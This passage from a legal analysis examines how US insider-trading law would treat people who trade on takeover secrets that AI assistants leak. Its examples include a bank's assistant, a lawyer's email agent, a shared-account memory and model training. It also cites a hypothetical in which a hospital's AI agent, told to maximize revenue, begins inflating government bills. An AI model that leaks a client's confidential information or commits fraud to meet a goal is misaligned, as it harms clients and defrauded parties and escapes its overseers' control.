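The trader in the bank variant is in much the same position as O'Hagan. His employer holds a client's secret, he has no part in the deal, and he comes across the secret at work. He owes the bank loyalty as an employee, and the bank owes the bidder confidentiality. If he buys 1,000 Calder shares for himself and tells nobody, he deceives both the bank and the bidder. The assistant's mistake in showing him the draft doesn't release him from his duty, any more than finding it on a photocopier would. If he buys the shares for the bank's own account, the bank is hardly a victim, but the bidder still is, because it shared its plans to get advice.

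The bank, as the deployer, chose the assistant and set its permissions. Letting the draft reach the trader may breach the bank's agreement with the bidder. But careless permissions do not deceive anybody, so the bank has not committed fraud merely by running an assistant that leaks information. Its duty to supervise its staff is a separate matter.

In the email variant, whether the investor has a duty of confidence depends largely on who he is. An old friend who regularly hears about the lawyer's work and has always kept it to himself probably has one under the second part of Rule 10b5-2, but a stranger who writes to her hoping for information does not. A confidentiality request at the bottom of the agent's message would not change that, because the stranger would have to agree to it.

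The stranger might, however, reply that he will keep the information to himself. He would then have agreed to maintain it in confidence, although he made the promise to a piece of software. The rule does not specify who must receive the promise. A court could treat a promise to the lawyer's agent as a promise to the lawyer, particularly if the stranger thought he was writing to her. But he would already have had the information when he made the promise, so he could argue that he received nothing in return for it.

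If the investor owes no duty of his own, the government would have to argue that the lawyer tipped him, and that argument depends on what she knew and what she stood to gain. It is not enough that the secret belonged to her client and that her agent gave it away.

### The partner on the shared account

In the household variant, if the couple are married, Rule 10b5-2 presumes that the husband had a duty, and he has to prove otherwise. The rule covers a husband who "receives or obtains" information from his wife, which seems broad enough to include an answer that an assistant composed from her notes. If they are not married, the family category does not apply, because the SEC deliberately left domestic partners out of it. The SEC said that the other two categories could cover them, but the government would then need to prove an agreement or a history of shared confidences.

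Prosecutors and the SEC are attempting something like this against Justin Jennings, the New Jersey man accused of trading on secrets from his partner's work laptop. O'Melveny's *Insider Trading by Personal Betrayal* (2026) describes the parallel civil and criminal cases, both from June 2026. Neither alleges that his partner tipped him or knew he was trading. The government says Jennings often stayed for days at her one-bedroom apartment, and she let him use the laptop unsupervised for his own purposes. It argues that he owed her a duty because of their history of sharing confidences and "by virtue of their close personal relationship".

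O'Melveny points out a difficulty with the government's case, which does not allege that the couple habitually shared business secrets. In *SEC v. Yun* (2003), a federal appeals court found that spouses who share business confidences, and generally keep them, can reasonably expect secrecy from each other. The SEC also relied on Rule 10b5-2 in two earlier cases about unmarried couples, *Meadow* and *Markin*, but both settled before a court could test the argument.

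Jennings could also challenge the rule itself. In *United States v. McGee* (2014), the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey upheld the part of the rule about shared confidences. McGee, a financial adviser, had traded on a merger secret confided by a man he had mentored in Alcoholics Anonymous. The court relied on *Chevron* deference, a doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in *Loper Bright* (2024) but did not automatically overturn older rulings that relied on it. A trial judge in New Jersey will therefore probably still follow *McGee*, and the more serious challenge would come on appeal.

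The lawyer's partner in the Calder example has a better defense than Jennings in one respect, because he was entitled to use the account. He could argue that nobody keeps secrets in a shared account with a memory. The government could answer that couples share accounts because they trust each other to be discreet. A court would probably want to know what the lawyer usually told him about her work, whether he had ever repeated any of it, and whether she had warned him about this deal.

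The lawyer's partner could also be a brazen fiduciary. Suppose that on Saturday he tells her what the assistant said and that he is going to buy Calder. He has not deceived her, so if she is the only person to whom he owes a duty, *O'Hagan* suggests that he has not committed fraud by misappropriation, even if she begs him not to buy. If she lets him go ahead without objecting, her own position becomes much worse, because she knows about the leak and the trade.

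### What the provider promised

In the training variant, the lawyer owed the bidder a duty and may well have broken it by using a consumer chatbot, but she didn't trade. The stranger traded but owed no duty to the bidder, the lawyer or her firm. That leaves the provider, whose duty depends largely on its terms.

A federal court in New York examined one set of consumer terms in February 2026. Bradley Heppner, a finance executive, was awaiting trial on charges of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of the investigation, he had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write reports about his possible defense, which he later shared with his lawyers. Proskauer's *SDNY Addresses Privilege and Work Product Implications of Using Unsecured Public AI* (2026) notes that he used a consumer version. FBI agents seized about 31 of these reports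 when they arrested him. His lawyers argued that the government could not read them because they were covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers, and the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation.

Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, rejected both arguments. Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff wrote that no relationship of trust like the one between lawyer and client "exists, or could exist" between a user and such a platform. He also found that the conversations were not confidential. In its privacy policy of February 2025, as he read it, Anthropic told users that it collected what they typed and what Claude answered, used both for training, and could pass them to others, including regulators. Even without a subpoena, Anthropic could "disclose personal data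 to third parties in connection with claims, disputes[,] or litigation."

Rakoff found it harder to decide whether Heppner had used Claude to get legal advice. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent, but he had acted on his own. Some of what he typed had come from his lawyers and may have been privileged. Rakoff held that Heppner had given up any privilege by sharing the information with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by telling any other outsider.

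The work product argument failed because Heppner's lawyers had neither written the documents nor asked for them. Judges do not all agree on this point. In *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), a magistrate judge in the same court protected material that a litigant had prepared without a lawyer's direction, but Rakoff declined to follow it. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs his decision with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which protected work product prepared with AI. Neither ruling conflicts with Rakoff's finding that the consumer terms left Heppner no reasonable expectation of confidentiality.

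On Rakoff's reading of those terms, it would be hard to show that a consumer provider had agreed to keep the Calder draft secret or that it shared a history of confidences with the lawyer. If the provider has no duty either, nobody in the training variant both owed a duty and traded, so the misappropriation theory fails. Consumer terms change, and many services now let users turn training off. Turning it off makes a lawyer less likely to cause this kind of leak, but the setting alone is not a promise of confidentiality.

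Law firms and banks can buy assistants under enterprise contracts, which typically promise much more protection. Practice Source's *Anything You Say to a Chatbot May Be Used Against You* reports that the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton thinks a privilege claim might be stronger if the tool comes with "contractual confidentiality commitments and no-training clauses", though no court had tested this when *Heppner* was decided.

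Suppose the provider's contract with the lawyer's firm requires it to keep the firm's documents confidential, use them only to run the service, and not train on them. The provider has then agreed to maintain the information in confidence, as Rule 10b5-2 requires. The limit on use also answers the objection that helped Cuban. If the provider secretly bought Calder shares after reading the draft, it would be deceiving the law firm much as O'Hagan deceived his client.

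This promise does not bind other users. If the provider breaks it by training on the draft, and a stranger learns the price from the next model, the stranger still owes nobody a duty. The law firm can sue the provider for breach of contract, and the provider may face other claims over what its assistant disclosed. But the provider's breach does not by itself make the stranger's purchase a fraud on the bidder.

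### An engineer who reads the prompts

Providers sometimes have staff review conversations, for example to investigate abuse. Suppose an engineer comes across the Calder draft this way and secretly buys shares. She deceives the provider, which trusted her with its customers' documents, and arguably the law firm as well. She might argue that only her employer signed the contract with the law firm, but that argument is weak because employees may not use an employer's confidential information for their own purposes. O'Hagan had no personal part in Grand Metropolitan's deal either.

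So the enterprise promise supports a case against the engineer, but the government may not need it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld mail and wire fraud convictions over leaks from a forthcoming *Wall Street Journal* column. The newspaper had a right to keep its own column secret until publication, whether or not it had promised secrecy to the companies discussed there. Similarly, an engineer who trades on a consumer's conversation betrays her employer if its rules require staff to keep conversations confidential, even though the employer has the right to train on the conversation.

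The enterprise promise matters more when the provider approves of the trading. Suppose the provider runs an investment fund and lets the fund's managers search customers' prompts. The managers are not deceiving their employer, so a case has to rest on a duty to the customers. Enterprise customers can say that the provider promised to use their documents only to run the service. Consumers would have to find a similar promise in terms that may give the provider wide rights over their data.

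The provider might protect itself by announcing in its terms that it trades on what customers type. Under *O'Hagan*, a clear enough warning could remove the deception, though few law firms would accept such terms. A warning to the law firm might not be enough if the provider also owed a duty to the bidder. Ordinary consent to training would not have the same effect, because users learn only that the company may improve its models with their text, not that it may trade on the information.

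Technology workers can face charges for trading on information. A Google employee, Michele Spagnuolo, faces an insider trading case involving prediction markets, where people bet on future events, according to Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*. The case falls under the Commodity Exchange Act, so it will not settle what a provider's engineer owes to customers under Rule 10b-5.

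### Why losing privilege does not release the buyer

Anyone who bought Calder on a chatbot's answer might cite *Heppner* in their defense, arguing that if the lawyer could not reasonably expect confidentiality when she typed in the draft, there was no confidence to break.

This reads too much into a ruling about evidence. Rakoff explained that courts construe attorney-client privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant proof out of a case. A company can forbid its employees to trade on many secrets that it could not withhold from a court. For example, a merger timetable prepared by a banker is usually confidential but not a communication with a lawyer. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) also stresses that Rakoff applied traditional principles and did not hold that using AI automatically waives privilege.

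The secret in *Heppner* was also Heppner's to give away, whereas the Calder secret belongs to the bidder, which did not accept the chatbot's terms. If the lawyer had pasted the draft into a consumer service, and the bank's trader had later found another copy in the bank's files, he could not claim that her mistake had ended his duty to his employer. Nor would it have made the information public, as long as the provider had not passed it on to the market.

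Expecting that a provider may disclose data is also different from expecting that someone may profit from it. A customer who knows that a bank will hand over records to a court has not given its tellers permission to trade on them. *Heppner* helps a defendant mainly on the narrower question of whether a consumer provider owed its user any confidentiality at all. Even on that question, it is one trial judge's decision about one set of terms, and other courts do not have to follow it.

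### Shares in a different company

The bank's trader might realize that buying Calder shares would look suspicious and buy shares in its closest competitor, Marlow, instead. Lawyers call this shadow trading. Marlow's shares may rise on the day of the Calder announcement if investors think that other bidders will now look for targets in the industry.

The classical theory does not cover the trader, who owes no duty to Marlow's shareholders. The misappropriation theory might, because it concerns his duty to the source of the information, which can forbid him to use its secrets to trade any company's securities. The SEC first made this argument against Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation. In 2016 he learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation, and within minutes he bought options in another drug company, Incyte. He made about $107,000 when the deal became public.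 A California jury found him liable in 2024, and Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat* records that the judge refused him a new trial and imposed a $321,000 penalty.

The evidence of Panuwat's duty included Medivation's insider trading policy, which barred employees from using the company's secrets to trade in its own shares or those of "another publicly traded company", including significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat argued that this list was complete and that Incyte, which sold different drugs for different cancers, was not on it. The trial court held that the word "including" meant the list only gave examples. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* notes that the court also relied on his confidentiality agreement, and found the news material to Incyte because both companies belonged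 to a small part of the drug market.

Panuwat appealed, and Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) describes the hearing on June 11, 2026. Judge VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and thought the wording favored Panuwat. He also pressed the SEC on its other theory, that Panuwat had a duty simply because Medivation had entrusted him with the information. That theory raises the question of whether a general duty of trust can forbid a trade that a written policy allows. Judge Nguyen was more skeptical of the defense and suggested that any error might be harmless if there was evidence that the two companies competed. Akin thought Panuwat might at most win a new trial. The court had not ruled when Akin wrote, and a decision for the SEC would be the first by a federal appeals court to accept shadow trading as a theory of liability.

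Legal scholars disagree about how far the duty extends when no policy or contract defines it. Ian Ayres and Joe Bankman suggested that an employee might be free to trade in another company's shares unless this could harm the employer, because an employer and an employee negotiating in advance would probably ban only harmful trades. Donald rejected that limit in *Trading in Substitute Securities*, written before the Panuwat case. He would forbid all such trading without permission, because general agency law does not require an employer to prove a loss when an agent profits from his position. He added that even a test based on harm would bar many trades, since they could damage the employer's reputation with the companies it deals with.

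Donald's view fits *O'Hagan* better, since the fraud there was the secret use of the client's information, whether or not the trade harmed the client. But his view makes the duty very broad. News of one takeover can affect suppliers, customers, rivals and whole market indexes, so an employee may find it hard to know which investments are still allowed.

An assistant could make shadow trading easier to commit and harder to recognize. The trader might ask which companies in Calder's industry look cheap, and the assistant, with the draft agreement in its context, might recommend Marlow without mentioning the deal. A filter that searched its answers for Calder's name or the $50 price would miss this. A clause that lets employees use client information only for the client's work would cover a purchase of Marlow shares. If the clause instead forbids trading in the client, the target and their competitors,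 the bank would have to argue about whether Marlow is a competitor, as the SEC has had to do in the case of Incyte.

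## Knowledge and personal benefit: can an assistant be a tipper?

A buyer who owes nobody a duty can still commit insider trading if the person who gave him the information, the tipper, broke a duty by doing so. In the Calder example, this matters most for the outside investor who emails the lawyer's agent and the stranger who gets the price from a newly trained model. Neither has betrayed anyone, so a tipping case against either of them needs a tipper. The assistant cannot owe the necessary duty, so the tipper would have to be the lawyer, the deployer or the provider, and a court would ask what each of them knew and stood to gain.

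### Dirks and the insider's motive

The test for tippers comes from *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983), a Supreme Court case about an analyst who helped to expose a fraud. In March 1973 Ronald Secrist, a former officer of Equity Funding of America, told the analyst, Raymond Dirks, that the company, which sold life insurance and mutual funds, had vastly overstated its assets. According to the Court's opinion, Dirks went to Los Angeles, where senior managers denied the story and some employees confirmed it. He urged a *Wall Street Journal* bureau chief to publish it, but the bureau chief did not believe so large a fraud was possible and feared a libel suit. Dirks also talked openly to clients and investors, and five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of Equity Funding's securities. In two weeks the share price fell from $26 to less than $15.

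The SEC censured Dirks. It argued that anyone who knowingly receives MNPI from an insider takes on the insider's duty not to trade on it or pass it to people who will. The Supreme Court thought this differed little from the equal-information rule it had rejected in *Chiarella*. It also worried that the SEC's rule would hinder analysts, who learn about companies by questioning the people who run them.

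Under *Dirks*, a tippee's duty derives from the insider's. He takes it on only if the insider broke a duty to the shareholders by telling him, and he knew or should have known that. An insider might disclose information without breaking that duty, for example by telling an analyst something he mistakenly believes the company has already announced or is too minor to move the price. The Court therefore looked to the purpose of the disclosure, asking whether the insider "personally will benefit, directly or indirectly, from his disclosure." Secrist and the employees who backed him up wanted to expose a fraud, so they broke no duty to the shareholders and Dirks took on no duty from them.

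The benefit can be money, or a better reputation that will lead to future earnings. A court can also infer it from a relationship that suggests a favor in return, from an intention to benefit the recipient, or from a gift of the information to a relative or friend who trades. The SEC Historical Society's *Fair To All People* notes that the SEC had long hoped to avoid showing motive. The Supreme Court replied that judges could look for objective signs of a benefit rather than try to determine what the tipper was thinking. Scienter is a separate requirement, and harm to investors does not prove it.

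An assistant's leak is close to the honest mistakes the Court had in mind, but an official who wrongly thinks the news is out still decides to speak. If the lawyer's agent sends out the Calder price while she is asleep, she has made no decision about that disclosure, and its purpose is hard to identify.

### A gift to a brother

The Supreme Court's *Salman v. United States* (2016) shows how little a tipper needs to gain. Maher Kara, an investment banker at Citigroup, told his older brother Michael about clients' mergers. Michael once called to ask for a favor, and when Maher offered him money, Michael asked for information instead. Maher told him about a coming acquisition, immediately regretted it and called back to beg him not to trade, although he expected Michael to trade anyway. Michael passed the tips to his friend Bassam Salman, Maher's brother-in-law, who made more than $1.5 million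 and split it with another relative.

Salman argued that Maher had received nothing for the tips. In *United States v. Newman* (2014), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, had held that a gift counted only if it brought the tipper at least a potential financial or similar gain. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that condition, reasoning that giving a relative a tip to trade on is the same as making the trade oneself and giving him the profits.

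The government had asked the Court to count a gift of information to anybody, so that a tipper would benefit whenever he disclosed a secret for a purpose other than the company's. The Court decided the case on the narrower ground of gifts to relatives and friends. In *United States v. Martoma* (2017), a dissenting judge on the Second Circuit wrote that relatives and friends are treated specially because they are very unlikely to have a legitimate commercial use for the information. The majority was willing to infer a benefit if the tipper expected the recipient to trade. As Davis recounts, the court later replaced that opinion with one based on what the tipper intended.

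Most leaks from an assistant would fall outside even the government's broad version of the rule. The government told the Supreme Court that, to convict a tippee, it must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the tipper expected someone to trade on the information. The lawyer who pastes the Calder draft into a chatbot to check its definitions expects a list of errors and doesn't expect anyone to trade.

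### Loud commuters and a football coach

A tipper can be liable without meaning to cause a trade. In *SEC v. Obus* (2012), the SEC alleged that Thomas Strickland, who was working at GE Capital on financing for the takeover of SunSource, told a college friend about the deal. The friend allegedly told his boss, the hedge fund manager Nelson Obus, whose fund bought about 5% of SunSource and made some $1.3 million. The Second Circuit sent the case to trial and said a reckless disclosure could be enough for liability. A jury cleared all three men in 2014.

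The court explained recklessness with an example. A man on a commuter train discusses a deal too loudly on his phone, and a stranger eavesdrops and trades. The court saw little more than negligence in this, and no benefit that the man could expect. If he knows that a friend who may trade is within earshot, he is at least reckless, and his gift of information to the friend counts as the benefit. Michael and colleagues read *Obus* to mean that tippers need not know exactly which legal duty they are breaking, but must understand that the disclosure would violate a confidence.

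A real case resembles that of the first commuter. In June 1981 Barry Switzer, the football coach at the University of Oklahoma, was sunbathing on the bleachers at a track meet when he overheard George Platt, a company executive he knew, telling his wife that Phoenix Resources, a listed company, might be sold or liquidated. Switzer told some friends, and they bought shares. In *SEC v. Switzer* (1984), a federal judge found that Platt had not realized Switzer could hear him, had not meant to tip anyone and had gained nothing. Platt had therefore broken no duty to Phoenix's shareholders, so Switzer won even though he had known he was listening to an insider.

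In *Mapping the Future of Insider Trading Law*, the law professor John Coffee calls this combination "careless tipper/corrupt tippee" and lists it among several gaps that he compares in size to the Washington Square Arch. His example is a young lawyer who names a takeover target in a crowded elevator. He wrote in 2013, almost a decade before ChatGPT, so AI did not create the gap.

Coffee suggested adapting a rule from the law of lost property, which generally treats someone who finds a lost watch as holding it for the owner. A similar rule could forbid people to trade on information they receive by accident. But he doubted that the SEC should cover every accidental release, because such a broad rule would also threaten people who had gained an advantage legitimately, and he thought deception should remain the core of the offense. He also read *Obus* as a possible step toward closing the gap.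 Its summary of what makes a tippee liable does not include a benefit, though the same paragraph requires one for the tipper. If the tipper must still benefit, the young lawyer in the elevator is not a tipper.

An accidental leak through an assistant differs from Platt's conversation in ways that help both sides. Platt's voice carried a few feet for a few minutes, whereas a misfiled draft agreement can reach anyone who asks the right question, day after day. The prosecution would say that a professional who creates such a risk is worse than careless. The defense would say that Platt knew he was speaking aloud in a public place, while the lawyer had no idea the draft was reaching anyone. After the first reported leak, though, the person responsible for the assistant can no longer claim, as Platt could, not to know that information was getting out.

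### Looking for a tipper in the four variants

The bank's trader owes his own duty to his employer and its client, so the government can bring a case against him without identifying a tipper. If he tells a friend about Calder and the friend buys the shares, the government must identify a tipper to bring a case against the friend. The trader is then an ordinary tipper, even though he learned the price from a machine.

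In the household variant, a court might find that the lawyer's partner owed her no duty, because they had no history of sharing confidences. The government could then try to show that she tipped him. *Salman* makes the personal benefit easy to prove if she gave him the information as a gift, and a partner is an obvious recipient of such a gift. But she was not a willing tipper, because the assistant made the note on Tuesday to help with her work and she did not know it would surface on Saturday. The Jennings case that O'Melveny describes has no willing tipper either.

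The lawyer's position would change if an earlier leak had warned her. Suppose that in the spring the assistant told her partner about another client's deal, he bought shares, and she found out. She then started work on Calder using the same account and left the assistant's memory on. She would now resemble the commuter who knows that his friend is in the next seat, and a jury could infer that she was content for her partner to have the information, or at least that she ignored an obvious risk.

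The lawyer in the training variant deliberately disclosed the draft to the provider, not to the stranger, and got help with her drafting in return. That help is a poor fit for the personal benefit *Dirks* requires, because it had nothing to do with the secret's value to a share trader, and she would have received the same help with a lease. Even if she broke her client's confidence, *Dirks* and the cases that apply it to misappropriation would not make the stranger a tippee.

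The government's case is strongest in the email variant, because the message goes out in the lawyer's name to an investor who asked for it, and he might be pleased enough to send her some business. Whether that is a personal benefit depends on how she came to put the agent in charge of her inbox.

### What could count as the benefit?

A model has no use for money and no friends to enrich, and it receives no reward for an ordinary answer to a user months after training. One could argue that it still seeks a kind of reward. As Manabat explains, developers train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, and this helps to shape the assistant. An assistant that reveals the Calder price may be doing what received high scores in training. But a program uses those scores only to adjust the model's weights. *Dirks* concerned insiders who exploit a company's secrets for themselves,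 and its test makes sense only for someone who could have traded on the secret and kept the profit.

The provider earns money from the stranger's subscription, but no more for the answer about Calder than for any other. If the stranger pays $20 a month and asks 400 questions, each answer brings in 5 cents. The subscription pays for access to the assistant, so it is weak evidence that the provider disclosed the Calder price in order to profit. Dirks had a more direct interest. The Supreme Court noted that one institution had promised him about $25,000 in commissions, although it was unclear whether any business followed. He still won, because liability depended on whether the insiders had benefited from tipping him.

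Revenue would be much better evidence if the provider charged for secrets. If it sold hedge funds an expensive "deal insight" service, knowing that the answers drew on law firms' confidential documents, the funds would be paying for MNPI, much as if they had bribed a clerk. The employees who designed the service would have knowledge and a motive. If the provider had also promised the law firms confidentiality, all the parts of a conventional tipping case would be present.

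If the bank's trader buys Calder shares for the bank's own account, the bank profits directly from the failure of its information barrier. But under *Dirks* the benefit is a sign of the insider's purpose in disclosing, and because the leak was an accident, nobody at the bank had such a purpose. If the trading desk repeatedly made money on clients' deals, however, and a manager whose bonus depended on the desk noticed the cause and left the permissions unchanged, his bonus would start to look like a reason for the leak.

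Suppose the lawyer had told her email agent, "Be as helpful as you can to these investors, because they send us work." She wanted their goodwill, and goodwill that produces future earnings is one of the benefits *Dirks* names. Her lawyers would reply that she wanted to earn it through prompt and useful answers and never intended the agent to disclose a client's secret. The main question would probably be whether she was reckless. If she gave the agent access to live deal files and let it answer outsiders unsupervised, the leak rates that Guo and colleagues had published for such agents would weaken her defense, even though they selected tasks in which leaks were likely.

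Some versions of the Calder story can therefore supply a personal benefit, but only because a person wanted something from the disclosure or knowingly let it continue. Money received as a side effect of an accidental disclosure would be a weak substitute for that intent or knowledge.

### Does misappropriation need a benefit at all?

*Dirks* was a classical-theory case, whereas a case against the bidder's lawyer would rest on misappropriation. It is not obvious that the same personal-benefit test should apply, because the client loses its secret whether the lawyer gives away the takeover plan for cash, out of vanity or for no reason.

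In the 1990s the Second Circuit did not require a benefit to the tipper in misappropriation cases. The Eleventh Circuit did require one in *SEC v. Yun* (2003). Donna Yun knew that her husband's company would announce a loss, and a colleague at her real estate office bet against its shares. The court held that the SEC had to prove she expected to benefit from tipping him, and it ordered a new trial because the jury instructions had omitted this requirement. It thought the evidence could support a finding of benefit, since she might have wanted to stay on good terms with a friend and business partner.

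The court's main reason in *Yun* was consistency. An insider who leaks a company's secret betrays the company as well as its shareholders, so nearly every classical case could also be a misappropriation case. If misappropriation required no benefit, the SEC could avoid *Dirks* by pleading classical cases as misappropriation. *Obus* also applied the benefit test to both theories. The Supreme Court has not settled the point. In *Salman*, the two sides agreed that the test applied to both theories, and the Court assumed that it did.

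Davis accepts that classical cases are also misappropriation cases but concludes that the benefit requirement should be dropped from both. In his view, the wrong is the unauthorized trade. If a company tells its employees not to trade on its secrets, an employee who does so breaks the rule whether he makes or loses money. *Salman* treats the tipper's benefit as a substitute for the profit he could have made by trading himself. Davis argues that if liability doesn't depend on profit, it shouldn't depend on a substitute for profit either, and it should be enough that the tippee traded on what the tipper gave him.

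He also thinks the Court's concern for analysts is out of date. Since 2000, the SEC's Regulation FD has required companies to make public what they tell securities analysts, so companies are no longer supposed to give analysts private briefings of the kind *Dirks* protected. Vollmer (2021), in *Explaining Dirks*, would instead narrow tipping liability. He argues that the Court meant to allow tipping claims only in narrow circumstances where the insider's wrongdoing was not in doubt, and that agencies and courts have constantly expanded them since.

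Davis has the better account of what the source loses. *Yun* is more persuasive that, in practice, the personal benefit test separates corrupt disclosures from honest and clumsy ones. Without the test, courts would need another way to separate them, and scienter is the obvious candidate. The dispute matters less for the Calder leaks than it first appears, because Davis describes tipping as giving someone confidential information and permitting him to trade on it. A lawyer whose agent answers an email overnight has not given anyone that permission. Davis's reform would catch a lawyer who saw the agent's draft reply, recognized the secret and sent it anyway, even if she gained nothing by doing so.

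### The criminal fraud statutes

Prosecutors can also try to avoid the benefit test by charging a different crime. Manabat points to section 1348 of the federal criminal code, a securities fraud statute that only prosecutors can use. Prosecutors can try a similar approach with the older wire fraud statute.

*United States v. Blaszczak* tested both. David Blaszczak, a consultant to hedge funds, learned of upcoming changes to Medicare payments from an official at the agency that runs the program. He told two partners at the hedge fund Deerfield, which bet against companies that would lose money from the changes. In 2018 a jury acquitted all four men of securities fraud under Rule 10b-5, which the judge had said required a personal benefit, but convicted them of other offenses for which he had given no such instruction. The Second Circuit upheld the convictions in 2019 and held that the *Dirks*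 test does not apply to wire fraud or section 1348.

The Supreme Court vacated that decision in January 2021 because a ruling in another case had narrowed the kinds of property that the fraud statutes protect. In December 2022 the Second Circuit reconsidered the case and threw out the fraud convictions because a regulator's confidential plans are not its property. It did not decide again whether the statutes require a personal benefit. One judge wrote separately to criticize the earlier answer, which would have let prosecutors bypass *Dirks* by choosing another statute.

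A bidder's secret price is more conventional property than a regulator's plans, because *Carpenter* protects confidential business information. In *United States v. Chastain* (2025), the Second Circuit required such information to have commercial value to the business that owns it, and a takeover price clearly does. The criminal statutes could therefore matter if, for example, a provider's employee knowingly passed the Calder price to a stranger without any personal benefit that a court would recognize. They would not cover an accidental disclosure, because wire fraud and section 1348 both require an intent to defraud, which prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt.

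### Whose state of mind?

Even without the benefit test, someone must have acted with scienter. Legal writers disagree about what happens to this requirement when software acts. Their answers can be tested on a leak that nobody foresaw. Suppose the bank has set its permissions correctly and tested them. It also runs an assistant for outside clients, which can read three apparently harmless documents about Project Heron, the code name for the purchase. The assistant works out that the target is Calder and mentions it to a client who has promised the bank nothing. The client then buys 1,000 shares.

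Hall (2026), in *Agentic AI And Securities Law*, calls the problem "the vanishing defendant". A summary by his firm, Davis Polk (*Agentic AI and securities law*), quotes his argument that liability, disclosure and enforcement depend on attributing conduct to people and assessing "their intent and control". An agent that plans and acts for long periods without human direction conflicts with a system that depends on establishing "who decided what, and why."

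Peterson and Nolette, two lawyers at the firm Wiley, illustrate the argument with an example in a 2025 article on Mondaq. A struggling hospital tells an AI agent to maximize its revenue without breaking the law. After some months, the agent begins to inflate the bills it sends to the government. No person has "knowingly" or "willfully" committed fraud. The managers may have been negligent, but negligence is not enough for a conviction under statutes of this kind. A prosecutor also can't easily charge the company, because corporate guilt usually depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees.

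Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, adds that intent is hard to prove when a neural network makes the decision. Courts can question people and read their emails and memos to learn what they were thinking, but they can't get a comparable account of a neural network's reasons. If its developers could not foresee what it would do, its behavior is also weak evidence of their intentions.

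Hall's diagnosis is right about the tipper in the Heron leak. No one at the bank knew that the assistant would disclose the purchase, so no one intended it. But Hall is concerned mainly with agents that act in the market themselves, where there may be no guilty person. Here the client who placed the order is easy to find, and he escapes a tipping charge for the same reason Switzer did in a case that involved no software. Bathaee's problem is also less serious for leaks than for trades. A court doesn't need to know why the model mentioned Calder, because the relevant facts are who gave the model the documents and what that person had been told, and emails and memos record those facts.

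Michael and colleagues build on that kind of evidence. Without attributing a guilty mind to a model, the SEC could ask how a firm approved its data sources, whether anyone knew they contained MNPI, how the firm set and monitored permissions, and whether a person reviewed the output. Employees who design, deploy or supervise a model may create liability if they know it can use MNPI in breach of a duty, or consciously avoid finding out. A court may sometimes attribute their knowledge to the firm.

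The great advantage of this approach is that it needs no new law. Companies already act through employees, software and routines, and courts already infer knowledge from ignored warnings. The approach would work well against a bank whose engineers reported in May that its assistant was revealing deal documents, and whose managers postponed the fix until autumn. The Skadden lawyers write mainly about models that trade or advise on trades, but the same questions apply to a model that passes on information in conversation.

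Under this approach, nobody is to blame for the Heron leak, because nobody knew or avoided knowing. This is arguably the correct result, since the bank was careful. The approach works less well when knowledge is scattered. Suppose one employee knows that the draft agreement is in a certain folder, and another knows that the assistant can read the folder, but neither knows both facts. The bank as a whole has every fact it needs to predict the leak. Michael and colleagues concede that a firm does not automatically inherit every fact its employees know, and combining the knowledge of two innocent employees does not obviously give the bank a guilty state of mind. Large organizations that run assistants over millions of files will often be in this position.

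In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should hold the people and companies that use AI programs to objective standards instead of looking for intent. They compare an AI program to an agent that acts for people and creates risks but has no intentions. If liability depends on intention, they warn in a line quoted in the Mondaq article, "that might immunize the use of AI programs from liability." The law could instead require users to take reasonable care, hold them strictly liable, or presume that they intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do.

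Fairness is a strong argument for an objective standard. A bank that replaces a human research assistant with software should not become less responsible for what the assistant tells clients. An objective standard also deals with knowledge scattered among employees, because the court asks what a careful bank would have found out and does not need to determine which employee knew what. A lawyer who lets an AI agent answer strangers from her deal files would struggle to claim that she took reasonable care.

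The presumption about foreseeable consequences does not apply to the Heron leak, because the leak was unforeseeable. A negligence rule would probably clear the bank as well, given its testing. Of the three standards, only strict liability would make the bank pay. But a court could not use negligence or strict liability under Rule 10b-5, because the Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that section 10(b) requires scienter, and repeated this in *Dirks*. Ayres and Balkin are therefore describing what other laws do or what Congress might enact, and Hall likewise calls on Congress to act.

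Critics of strict liability think a state-of-mind requirement is useful. In 2024 the Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* argued against the FAIRR Act, a bill that it said would remove or weaken that requirement for AI providers. Such requirements partly reflect whether a defendant was in a good position to prevent the harm, and a provider often is not. Bathaee objects that strict liability is meant to encourage precautions, and people cannot take precautions against behavior they cannot foresee.

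That objection is weaker for leaks than for most of what AI systems do, because the bank can decide which documents the assistant reads even though it cannot predict what the assistant will write. If the clients' assistant had not had access to any of the Heron papers, it could not have combined them. Likewise, the provider in the training variant can leave customers' conversations out of the training data. Neither precaution requires understanding the model, though both make the assistant less useful.

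Bathaee prefers a sliding scale of liability. When a person makes the decision with an AI system's help, the usual tests of intent would mostly still apply. When the system acts on its own, liability would depend on how transparent it was, what limits its creators and users had set, and how closely they watched it. Choudhuri, in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, also proposes liability that varies with supervision, because tracing scienter to identifiable decision-makers works poorly for autonomous systems. On this scale, the bank that tested its assistant would bear little or no liability, while the lawyer who never looked at her agent's outgoing mail would bear a good deal, even if she never thought about the investor or his shares.

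## The person who trades on the answer

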